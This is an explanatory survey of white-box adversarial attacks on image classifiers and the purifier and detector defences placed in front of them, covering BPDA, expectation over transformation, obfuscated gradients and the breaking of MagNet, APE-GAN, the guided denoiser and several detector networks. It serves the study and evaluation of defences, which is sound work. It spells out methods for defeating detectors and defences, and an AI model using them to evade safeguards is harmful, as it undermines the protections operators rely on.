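# White-box attacks on neural-network defences and the classifiers behind them

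## How a defence and a classifier can be attacked as one function

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The picture usually looks the same to a person. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Szegedy and colleagues and, separately, Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 how to make such inputs for neural networks by treating the attack as an optimisation problem and following a gradient.

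Many of the defences that followed leave the classifier unchanged and put a second component in front of it, often another neural network. A purifier transforms the input to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. A detector rejects inputs that it scores as adversarial. Both have done well in tests where the attacker prepared the image without taking them into account. But an attacker who has copies of the defence and the classifier can join them into one longer network and attack that, and much of the dispute about these defences is about whether the tester did this properly.

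### The budget and the score

The limit on the change is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Researchers usually measure it as either the largest change to any single pixel (the l-infinity norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the l2 norm). A common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, is an l-infinity budget of 8/255. This lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to eight of its 255 steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. These limits are a convention, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this kind of threat highly limited and an imperfect match for real attackers. Yet they argue that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

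Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Ideally, testers would measure it under the best possible attack, which finds the worst change within the budget for every image. That attack is usually infeasible to compute, so they run the strongest one they have. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack, and a stronger attack can reduce a reported 60% to zero on the same model.

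A single percentage is also an average, so it can hide large differences between examples. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted deliberately mislabelled examples in the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier, then searched for small changes that would make the model predict the true label. They succeeded for 91% of the planted examples, at a budget where a standard attack misled the model on 37% of ordinary images. Some gap was expected, because they had chosen the planted examples for being fragile.

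### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), sets out the standard distinctions between adversaries according to what they know. A zero-knowledge adversary makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone, unaware that there is a detector. This kind of attack is now called "oblivious". A limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge adversary, or white-box attacker, also has the detector's parameters and tries to get past both the classifier and the detector at once.

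"Grey-box" has several definitions, so a grey-box figure means little unless the reader checks what the attacker lacked. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) lists three definitions in use. In the first, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and training data but not its parameters or the defence. In the second, the attacker knows the architecture and the defence strategy but not the parameters of either. In the third, which is the same as the oblivious attack, the attacker has the whole classifier, including its parameters, but is unaware of any defence. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo et al., 2017) uses both "gray-box" and "white-box" in one passage to describe an experiment in which the attacker had the network but not the image transformation applied before it.

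The definition of a white-box attacker varies less. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the attacker full access to the defence and to the classifier's architecture and weights. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers it draws at test time, but not their values. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the enemy knows everything about the system except a small secret key. Carlini and colleagues add that a legitimate secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Fresh randomness for every image meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtraction.

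Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue against testing only weaker attackers, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini and Wagner had considered the oblivious attacker, who is unaware of the defence, only to show that some defences failed even then. By 2019, as Carlini and colleagues report, the two regretted not making that purpose explicit and discouraged others from citing their paper to justify so weak a test. An attack can be much stronger when it accounts for the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers that need little computation on web-shop pages of the kind that AI agents read. With JPEG compression as the purifier, accuracy was 40.0% against a grey-box attacker who did not know the defence and 8.3% once the attack took the compression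 into account. With added Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

### The gradient of the combined system

Write g for the purifier and f for the classifier, so that the defended system returns f(g(x)). Let L(f(g(x)), y) be the loss, a number that grows as the system becomes more wrong about the true label y. The attacker wants to know how each pixel of x affects that number. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer:

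∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = g(x)

The right-hand factor is the classifier's gradient, computed at the purified image. J_g(x) is the Jacobian of the purifier, a table of how much each output pixel of g changes when each input pixel changes. Multiplying by its transpose carries the classifier's gradient back through the purifier to the pixels that the attacker controls. Standard software for training neural networks performs this multiplication layer by layer without storing the full table, and the calculation is the same whether a layer belongs to the defence or the classifier. An oblivious attacker instead uses ∇ₓ L(f(x), y), which leaves out the Jacobian and takes the classifier's gradient at the raw image rather than the purified one.

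With the end-to-end gradient in hand, the attacker needs a procedure for using it. The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test. For an l-infinity budget applied to a purified system, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(g(xₜ)), y) ) )

Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, in which each pixel should move. The projection Π moves any pixel that a step has carried outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. PGD takes many smaller steps, usually starting from a random point within the budget, and is often restarted several times.

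Mądry and colleagues had an empirical reason for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find a much higher loss. However, their networks were ordinary classifiers, with no defence in front of them to interfere with the gradients.

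When g is a smooth neural network, an existing attack may be enough. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through a trained denoiser and its classifier together, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, both equal to 0.5. The classifier computes the score 3a − b − 0.85 and classifies the image correctly when the score is positive. For the clean image, the score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.85 = 0.15. The purifier replaces both pixels with their mean, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1.

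An oblivious attacker considers only the classifier. Its gradient is (3, −1), so darkening a and brightening b lowers the score. The change (−0.1, +0.1) gives the image (0.4, 0.6) and a score of 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.85 = −0.25, which is wrong by a wide margin. With the purifier in place, however, both pixels are replaced by their mean, 0.5, so the classifier receives the clean image and the score returns to 0.15. The purifier would cancel this attack at any budget.

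A white-box attacker uses the gradient of the purifier and classifier combined. Every entry in the purifier's Jacobian is ½, and multiplying its transpose by (3, −1) gives (1, 1). Setting both pixels to their mean in the classifier's score confirms this, since the defended score simplifies to a + b − 0.85. The attacker should therefore darken both pixels. The change (−0.1, −0.1) gives (0.4, 0.4), which the purifier leaves unchanged, and the score is 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05. The attack succeeds with a change that the oblivious attacker would have considered poor.

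The purifier still helps, because it halves the largest drop in the score that an attacker can cause. For a linear score, this drop is the budget times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, which is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4 without the purifier and 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 with it. If the clean score had been 0.25, an attacker could have pushed the bare classifier's score down to −0.15 but the defended one's only to 0.05, so averaging would have kept the classification correct against every permitted change. The defended classifier survives the oblivious test whether or not averaging provides this robustness, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

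### Gradients that mislead

All this assumes that the computed gradient points in a direction that helps the attack. Some defences break this assumption because their design makes gradient descent fail. Athalye and colleagues called this problem "obfuscated gradients" and found three ways it happens.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. JPEG compression, for example, includes rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies by this derivative, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero too. Undefended classifiers can have a similar problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary trained classifiers of ballot marks that returned gradients of exactly zero because they were so confident that floating-point arithmetic ran out of precision. A modified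 loss function solved the problem.

The remedy for a shattered gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards and a differentiable substitute backwards. Many purifiers return something close to their input, g(x) ≈ x, and for them the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), taken at z = g(x)

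The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified image, as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. More generally, the attacker can compute gradients through any smooth function that resembles the layer that is hard to differentiate. The resulting gradients are slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. The forward pass must still use the real layer. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

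BPDA can itself give misleading results, as the two-pixel example shows. The averaging purifier leaves the clean image unchanged, so the identity function matches its output there, but the two functions have different slopes, and the attack depends on the slope. Substituting the identity gives the gradient (3, −1), so the attacker takes the step (−0.1, +0.1), which the purifier cancels. A tester who stopped there would wrongly report that the system is robust, although the step (−0.1, −0.1) defeats it.

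Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, has the attacker optimise the average result over the draws. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x))

where t is the random transformation and t₁ to t_K are K samples of it. The attacker does not need to know which draw the defender will make. One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied resized each image at random and padded it at random before classification. Its authors had attacked a small fixed set of patterns and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. EOT took its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, and the attack still worked when Athalye and colleagues counted as successes only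 those images that the system got wrong ten times out of ten. Carlini and colleagues suggest a simple check on such attacks: freeze the randomness at one value. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is probably broken.

Vanishing and exploding gradients are typical of defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as its next input. Unrolling such a loop gives a very deep network, whose Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps. Over fifty steps, a gradient that halves at each step shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and one that doubles grows by the same factor. Diffusion purifiers, which clean an image in many small denoising steps, pose a related difficulty.

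Here the attacker can use reparameterisation, which means finding a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then searching over z instead of pixels. Because f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), the attacker does not have to differentiate through the purifier's loop, and the gradient has to pass through h only once. A real purifier may still change those outputs slightly, as happened with Defense-GAN, a purifier that searches for the closest image its generator can produce.

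### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues developed these techniques for a survey of the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially, under each paper's own threat model.

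| Defence | Data | Gradient problem | Result in the original paper | Accuracy after the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, partly stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | adaptive attack had 0% success | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | single-step attack only | 0% |
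| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Vanishing | attack success under 5% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 16% | 15% |

The two defences that survived both train the classifier on adversarial examples and put nothing in front of it. Cascade adversarial training's 15% accuracy was measured at about half the perturbation budget used for the other CIFAR-10 entries, so it is weaker than it looks next to the other defence's 47%.

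Thermometer encoding is the clearest example of a bad gradient weakening a defence as well as inflating its reported accuracy. The encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The original paper combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA, using a sloping ramp as the substitute for each hard step, cut that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The model had been trained against a weak attack, the only one that could be run through the encoding, and had learned to resist only that attack. The original paper's results included a sign of the problem, because adversarial examples copied from another model cut accuracy to 67%, further than the paper's white-box attack did.

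The figure of seven out of nine covers one year's papers at one conference and doesn't estimate how often later defences fail. It is also slightly harsh, because "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" presented its method as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

### The warning signs

From these cases Athalye and colleagues drew five signs that a defence is obfuscating its gradients:

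- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. More steps should never hurt, so the iterative attack is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack, which can only query the model or borrow examples from another one, does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more to work with.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 100% success. With no limit the attacker could swap in a picture of something else.
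- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

The misguided BPDA attack on the two-pixel system would set off several of these. The change (−0.1, +0.1) fails, and it still fails at three times the size. But 1 in 32 random points within the budget gives a negative score, so a few hundred guesses would almost certainly expose the error.

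The signs are good at catching an attack that has failed badly. The paper that introduced them warned that they may not cover every case. A year later, Carlini and colleagues built a much longer checklist around them and wrote that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. Many researchers still treated the absence of all five signs as evidence of genuine robustness, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that did so in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

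Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. They rely on the paper that introduced it for the claim that it shows none of the five signs. They trained a standard network on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, with and without the noise. Under ten-step PGD, the plain network kept 50.9% accuracy and the noisy one 60.6%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When they averaged 25 gradients at every step, as EOT prescribes, the noisy network fell to 44.5%, below the plain one. In all sixteen configurations they tried, across two architectures and two budgets, the noisy network did better than the baseline under PGD and worse under PGD with EOT. It kept much of its robustness, but that came from the adversarial training, not the noise.

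A defence can pass all five tests and still owe its gain to a bad gradient, probably because each test compares the attack only with something weak, such as a single step, a blind guess or a smaller budget. Moderate noise spoils a gradient only partly. One noisy sample still points roughly the right way, so ten steps beat one, white-box access beats black-box access, and the defence passes. Only a stronger attack shows that the original was weaker than it could be, in this case by about sixteen points. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the test, but note that even this may not reveal every case.

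Later papers still follow this practice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks a new defence against three such properties to rule out obfuscation, though it also reports results under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector's gradients must be informative because examples transferred from other models do less damage than white-box attacks, and leaves the full adaptive evaluation to future work. That argument can show that the gradients are of some use, but not that the attack is close to as strong as it could be.

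*DRIFT* (2025) checks the computed gradient more directly, by comparing it with a measured slope. It moves the image a tiny distance η in a direction v and the same distance the other way, divides the difference in loss by 2η, and checks whether the result matches the gradient's component along v. On the two-pixel system this test would have exposed the identity substitute, since the true slope along (1, −1) is zero and the substitute's is not. The test is less sensitive in high dimensions. *DRIFT* used ten random directions per image and found mismatches of roughly 0.001 to 0.01, for gradients of median length 1.67. The model's usual input has about 150,000 pixel values, and a random direction among that many is almost perpendicular to any given gradient, so the slope along it would typically be only about 0.004. If the reported mismatches are absolute rather than relative, they are about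 as large as the slopes being checked. Even when the local gradient is exact, following it can fail to produce a successful attack.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automatically screens for gradient masking, the broader term for useless gradients. It combines three signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and the combination did better than any signal alone.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) looks for faults in the attack's run. Its six indicators cover, among other things, zero gradients, losses that jump about under tiny changes, an optimiser that had not finished, and an attack that fools a stand-in model but not the real one. Most have a matching repair, such as BPDA, EOT or more steps. Pintor and colleagues re-ran published evaluations on 100 test images each. The original evaluation of JPEG compression used examples made for the undefended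 network. Such examples left 74% accuracy, while the repaired attack left about 1%. Accuracy for a defence with a deliberately jagged loss surface fell from 67% to 9%.

One of the faults was unrelated to any defence. The PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the run even when an earlier one had fooled the model, so it missed some successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues also applied their indicators to six well-regarded robust classifiers, using AutoAttack's gradient-based component. For each classifier, they found images on which the attack failed even with no limit on how much it could change the image, so those evaluations were also incomplete. They acknowledge that a stronger attack may still exist when no indicator fires, just as a program that passes its tests may still have bugs.

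## Trained denoisers: MagNet, APE-GAN and the guided denoiser

The simplest kind of purifier is an ordinary neural network that cleans a suspect image in a single pass. It has no rounding step or long loop to obstruct the end-to-end gradient. Three well-known defences of this kind, MagNet, APE-GAN and the guided denoiser, appeared in 2017. Their papers reported high accuracy under attack, but mostly against attacks computed without the purifier.

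### How the three defences work

Meng and Chen (2017) built MagNet from autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. They trained these only on normal images so that the defence would not depend on any particular attack. They assumed that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie outside it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should therefore copy those well and other inputs badly.

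MagNet uses an autoencoder in two ways. A detector rejects an image if the autoencoder's copy differs from it by more than a threshold, which catches large changes. A reformer handles small changes by passing the copy to the classifier in place of the image. When Meng and Chen tested MagNet on examples made for the classifier alone, its accuracy was above 99% on nine of ten attacks on MNIST and above 75% on all ten on CIFAR-10, counting rejected attacks as correct. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

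*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) instead uses attacked images to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator learns to restore the original image from an attacked one, while the discriminator learns to distinguish restored images from real ones. The generator's loss is 0.7 times the mean squared pixel error plus 0.3 times a penalty for failing to fool the discriminator. All the training attacks came from the single-step fast gradient sign method, but the generator also worked against other attacks. Under a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, the generator cut the classifier's error rate from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10.

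Shen and colleagues called these attacks white-box because the attacker had complete access to the classifier, but the attacker didn't use the generator. They had to store the examples as floating-point numbers because rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary picture seriously degraded them. Some of the examples might not have survived much milder processing than a trained generator.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) introduced the third defence, the guided denoiser, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They first trained a denoiser to match the original pixels. On ImageNet attacks with a budget of 16/255, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly worse than the 14.4% without any defence. The remaining error grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it was almost as large as the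 error the attack caused without denoising.

They therefore changed what the denoiser had to match:

L = ‖ f_l(x̂) − f_l(x) ‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised one, and f_l is the classifier's internal values at a late layer l. In the version Liao and colleagues preferred, these values are the logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network with shortcuts that carry fine detail past its compressed middle layers. It estimates the attacker's noise and subtracts it. They trained it on 210,000 attacked images, made from 30,000 originals by taking one to eight gradient steps on three classifiers. None of these attacks took the denoiser into account. Accuracy rose to 69.2% at 16/255 and was 75.2% at 4/255, close to the 76.2% on clean images.

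### First place in the NIPS competition

The guided denoiser then won the defence track of a competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran them against each other on 5,000 secret images, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The attackers did not have access to the defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the denoiser came first of 107 entries, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The winning entry used four denoisers, each trained for a different classifier, and averaged the classifiers' outputs.

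This was a better test than most defences get, since independent teams had an incentive to break the denoiser. But the ranking used the average over all attacks. The most effective attack left the winning denoiser with only 11.8% accuracy, even though the attackers couldn't see it, and this lowered its average over some 150 attacks by only about half a percentage point. The entry with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, finished 24th.

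### Attacks through the denoiser

An attacker with a copy of the guided denoiser can defeat it with standard PGD. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, ran two attacks on it at a budget of 2/255. Adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier left 75% accuracy on ImageNet, while PGD through the denoiser and classifier together left 0%. Athalye and Carlini also reduced its accuracy to 0%, at a budget of 4/255, using the released code and weights. When they picked a random target class for each image, unmodified PGD produced that class every time.

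The gradient was available and accurate, but the original tests had not used it, so the original accuracy did not come from an obfuscated gradient. Uesato and colleagues point to an earlier example, a 2014 paper in which Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of an MNIST classifier. The autoencoder helped against an attacker who ignored it, but the two networks together were easier to fool than the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues cite the same paper as the first to propose denoising autoencoders as a defence.

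APE-GAN failed in the same way. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, used their own attack, which has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest Euclidean change that makes the classifier choose a target class t, by minimising the squared size of the change plus a weighted loss. To attack APE-GAN they only had to insert the generator G into that loss:

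ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(G(x′))ᵢ − Z(G(x′))ₜ , 0 )

Z gives the logits, so the loss is positive while some other class has a higher logit than the target and zero otherwise. The attack succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner found that the generator increased the average distance between the attacked images and the originals by about a third, from 4.3 to 5.8. It also made faint lines added by the attack more visible. This is probably because the attack follows the generator's Jacobian, so it can find directions in which a small change to the input causes a larger change in the output. The generator's training on single-step attacks against a classifier did not include such inputs. The ratio is more informative here than the distances, because Carlini and Wagner do not name the dataset and both distances are well above the average changes they report for the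 attack.

A denoiser can succeed even when the cleaned image is further from the original than the attacked image was. Liao and colleagues found that their denoiser added more pixel noise than it removed, even when it restored the right class. They concluded that it worked partly by adding a helpful perturbation of its own. A network that can push an image towards the right class by changing its pixels can presumably also push it towards a wrong one if the attacker controls the input.

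### Attacking MagNet without its parameters

MagNet does not claim white-box security. Accuracy fell to about zero when the attacker had access to the reformer in use. The paper instead proposes a grey-box threat model, in which the attacker knows the classifier and everything about the defence's design and training except its trained parameters. To keep those parameters unpredictable, MagNet trains eight autoencoders with a penalty for resembling one another and picks one at random for each test.

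In Meng and Chen's experiment, an attack on one autoencoder almost never worked on another, where accuracy stayed above 90%. When the defence picked one of its eight autoencoders at random, accuracy was about 81%. This is roughly what one would expect, because the attacker guesses the wrong autoencoder seven times out of eight. But the attacker never tried to fool several autoencoders at once. Meng and Chen also set the attack's confidence to zero, so that it stopped as soon as the image was misclassified, although they noted that higher-confidence examples transfer better. They chose zero because the detectors, which would normally catch high-confidence examples, had been removed. The standard attack could not handle them.

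Carlini and Wagner removed these limitations while staying within the grey-box rules. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, different from the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for an image that fooled all of their copies. The quantity to minimise was

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

with

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max_{i≠t} Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

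The squared distance keeps the change small. The classifier loss ℓ_c penalises the image if it is not classified as the target after passing through each reformer Rⱼ. It sums the loss used on APE-GAN over the copies, but also requires the target to lead by a margin κ, which Carlini and Wagner set to 1. The margin reduces the risk that an example that fools the copies will fail on the defender's network. The detector loss ℓ_d adds a penalty whenever a detector's score Dⱼ exceeds its threshold τⱼ. Carlini and Wagner set their thresholds to reject 1% of normal images, whereas the defender's rejected 0.1%, so an image that passed their detectors could score somewhat higher on the defender's and still pass. A binary search chose the weights c and d, and each attack took 10,000 gradient steps.

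The resulting images fooled a MagNet that the attack had never used, with a success rate of 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average size of the change over 1,000 test images, with and without each defence.

| Defence | Data | Attack success | Change needed without defence | Change needed with defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
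| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

The defences made the attacker's task somewhat harder, but the changes to the images stayed small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about two of its 255 steps. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the MagNet attack, and they expected better settings to find even smaller changes. However, the released MagNet code did not cover CIFAR-10, so they rebuilt that version from the paper's description.

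### The dispute over oblivious attacks

In a footnote, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks they call white-box should be called oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's terms. They put little emphasis on stronger attackers because outsiders rarely get hold of a deployed model's weights, and they therefore considered black-box defences more useful in practice.

Meng and Chen argued that a purifier and a classifier together form another classifier, and that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples. A defence can therefore at best make these examples hard to find, which they considered impossible if the attacker knows everything. They compared the random choice of autoencoder to a cipher's secret key.

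The competition gives this position some support. Kurakin and colleagues write that denoising fails against attackers who know about it but can work in the black-box case, and they cite the winning entry as proof. Uesato and colleagues, who reduced the same denoiser's accuracy to 0%, also count it as progress against black-box attacks.

Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks is not useful, and that many earlier schemes had already achieved it. They pointed out that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is present and lack only its exact parameters. An oblivious test is therefore weaker than the setting the defenders considered realistic. They added that, in their experience, schemes that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

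For MagNet, the attack with 32 copies supports that last point. The comparison with cryptography fails because an autoencoder trained by the attacker is similar enough to the real one for the same image to fool both, whereas a wrong key gives a codebreaker almost no information. Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who claims grey-box security should attack a separately trained copy of the defence, not the bare classifier. The point is less certain for the guided denoiser, because neither team that broke it with full access also tried the attack with separately trained copies. The competition's 11.8% is only indirect evidence of how well that attack would work.

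### Denoisers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test new trained denoisers with oblivious attacks. In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) present a generative adversarial network much like APE-GAN that raises accuracy from near zero to 72% on average. They say they concentrate solely on white-box attacks, including AutoAttack, but they generate the attacked images from the target classifiers. The attacks never differentiate through the purifier, so the results are little evidence of how well it would withstand attacks that did.

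*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combines a transformer-based denoiser with a classifier retrained on its outputs. It reports 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but no attack computed through the denoiser. The attack appears weak from the paper's own figures. Without the retraining, accuracy was 71.7% under a single-step attack and 74.8% under PGD, although PGD should do more damage. This often happens when adversarial examples are made on a different network, because many steps can fit them too closely to that network. The paper also reports 64.8% for ordinary adversarial training under PGD at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), well above the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 at the smaller budget of 8/255.

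Other papers are more open about this gap or have begun to address it. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) tests a single attack based on Perlin noise, a kind of computer-generated texture, and acknowledges that it does not address attackers who know about the autoencoder. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) test against such attackers in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*. Their purifier adds partly learned, partly random noise to a voice recording before another network checks the speaker's identity. As with the guided denoiser, the protected network stays fixed and guides the purifier's training. The paper reports better robustness under white-box, black-box and "defender-aware adaptive" attacks. Listing the adaptive attacks separately implies that "white-box" again means access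 to the protected model alone.

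## Detector networks that reject suspicious inputs

MagNet's detector relied on an autoencoder's copying errors, but many other detectors are neural networks trained to tell attacked images from normal ones. To get past any detector, the attacker must find one small change that makes the classifier give the wrong answer and the detector accept the image.

Let D(x) be the detector's score, shifted so that the system rejects an image when the score is positive. The defender chooses the threshold, and a stricter one catches more attacks but also rejects more normal images. The share of normal images rejected is the false-positive rate. A detection figure means little without that rate, since a detector that rejects everything also catches every attack. Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better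 than guessing, and an AUC near 0 means that attacked images almost always score lower than normal ones.

### Ten detectors and a loss for each

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Several had performed very well against weak attacks. One, which took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

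Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together, and found that success depended largely on the choice of loss function. The easiest defence to attack was a network retrained with an extra class for adversarial images. Because rejection is just another output of this network, the ordinary attack, which raises the target class above all others, also avoids rejection.

For a separate detector network, they built the extra class themselves. They combined the classifier's logits Z and the detector's score D into one function with N + 1 outputs:

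G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ, for the N ordinary classes

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

If the largest logit is positive, G's last output is larger than all the others when D(x) is positive, and smaller than the largest of them when D(x) is negative. Any image that G assigns to an ordinary class therefore gets the same class from the classifier and passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear. Their attack uses a single constant to balance the loss against the size of the change to the image, and no constant works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude.

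Another detector used kernel density estimation. It compared an image's values in the last hidden layer with those of training images of the same class, and rejected images that had few close neighbours. For this one they added a penalty to the loss:

max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

KDE(x′) is the estimated density at the attacked image x′, and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty is zero once x′ has a higher estimated density than half of the training images.

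The hardest detector to beat ran the network 30 times with different neurons switched off at random (dropout) and rejected the image if the predictions varied too much. When Carlini and Wagner put this variance into G, the detector still caught 60% of attacks, because the variance was computed from probabilities rather than logits and its size changed too much during the search. They replaced it with the ordinary loss summed over several fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off. An image that every copy assigns to the target class will also have a low variance. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

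The table shows the average Euclidean change that the attacks needed.

| Detector | Loss used | MNIST (2.05 with no detector) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Ordinary loss | 2.26 | under 5% more |
| Separate network | Combined function G | 2.31 | under 5% more |
| Network reading inner layers | Combined function G | – | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Kernel density | Ordinary loss plus penalty | 3.81 | detector failed even against oblivious attacks |
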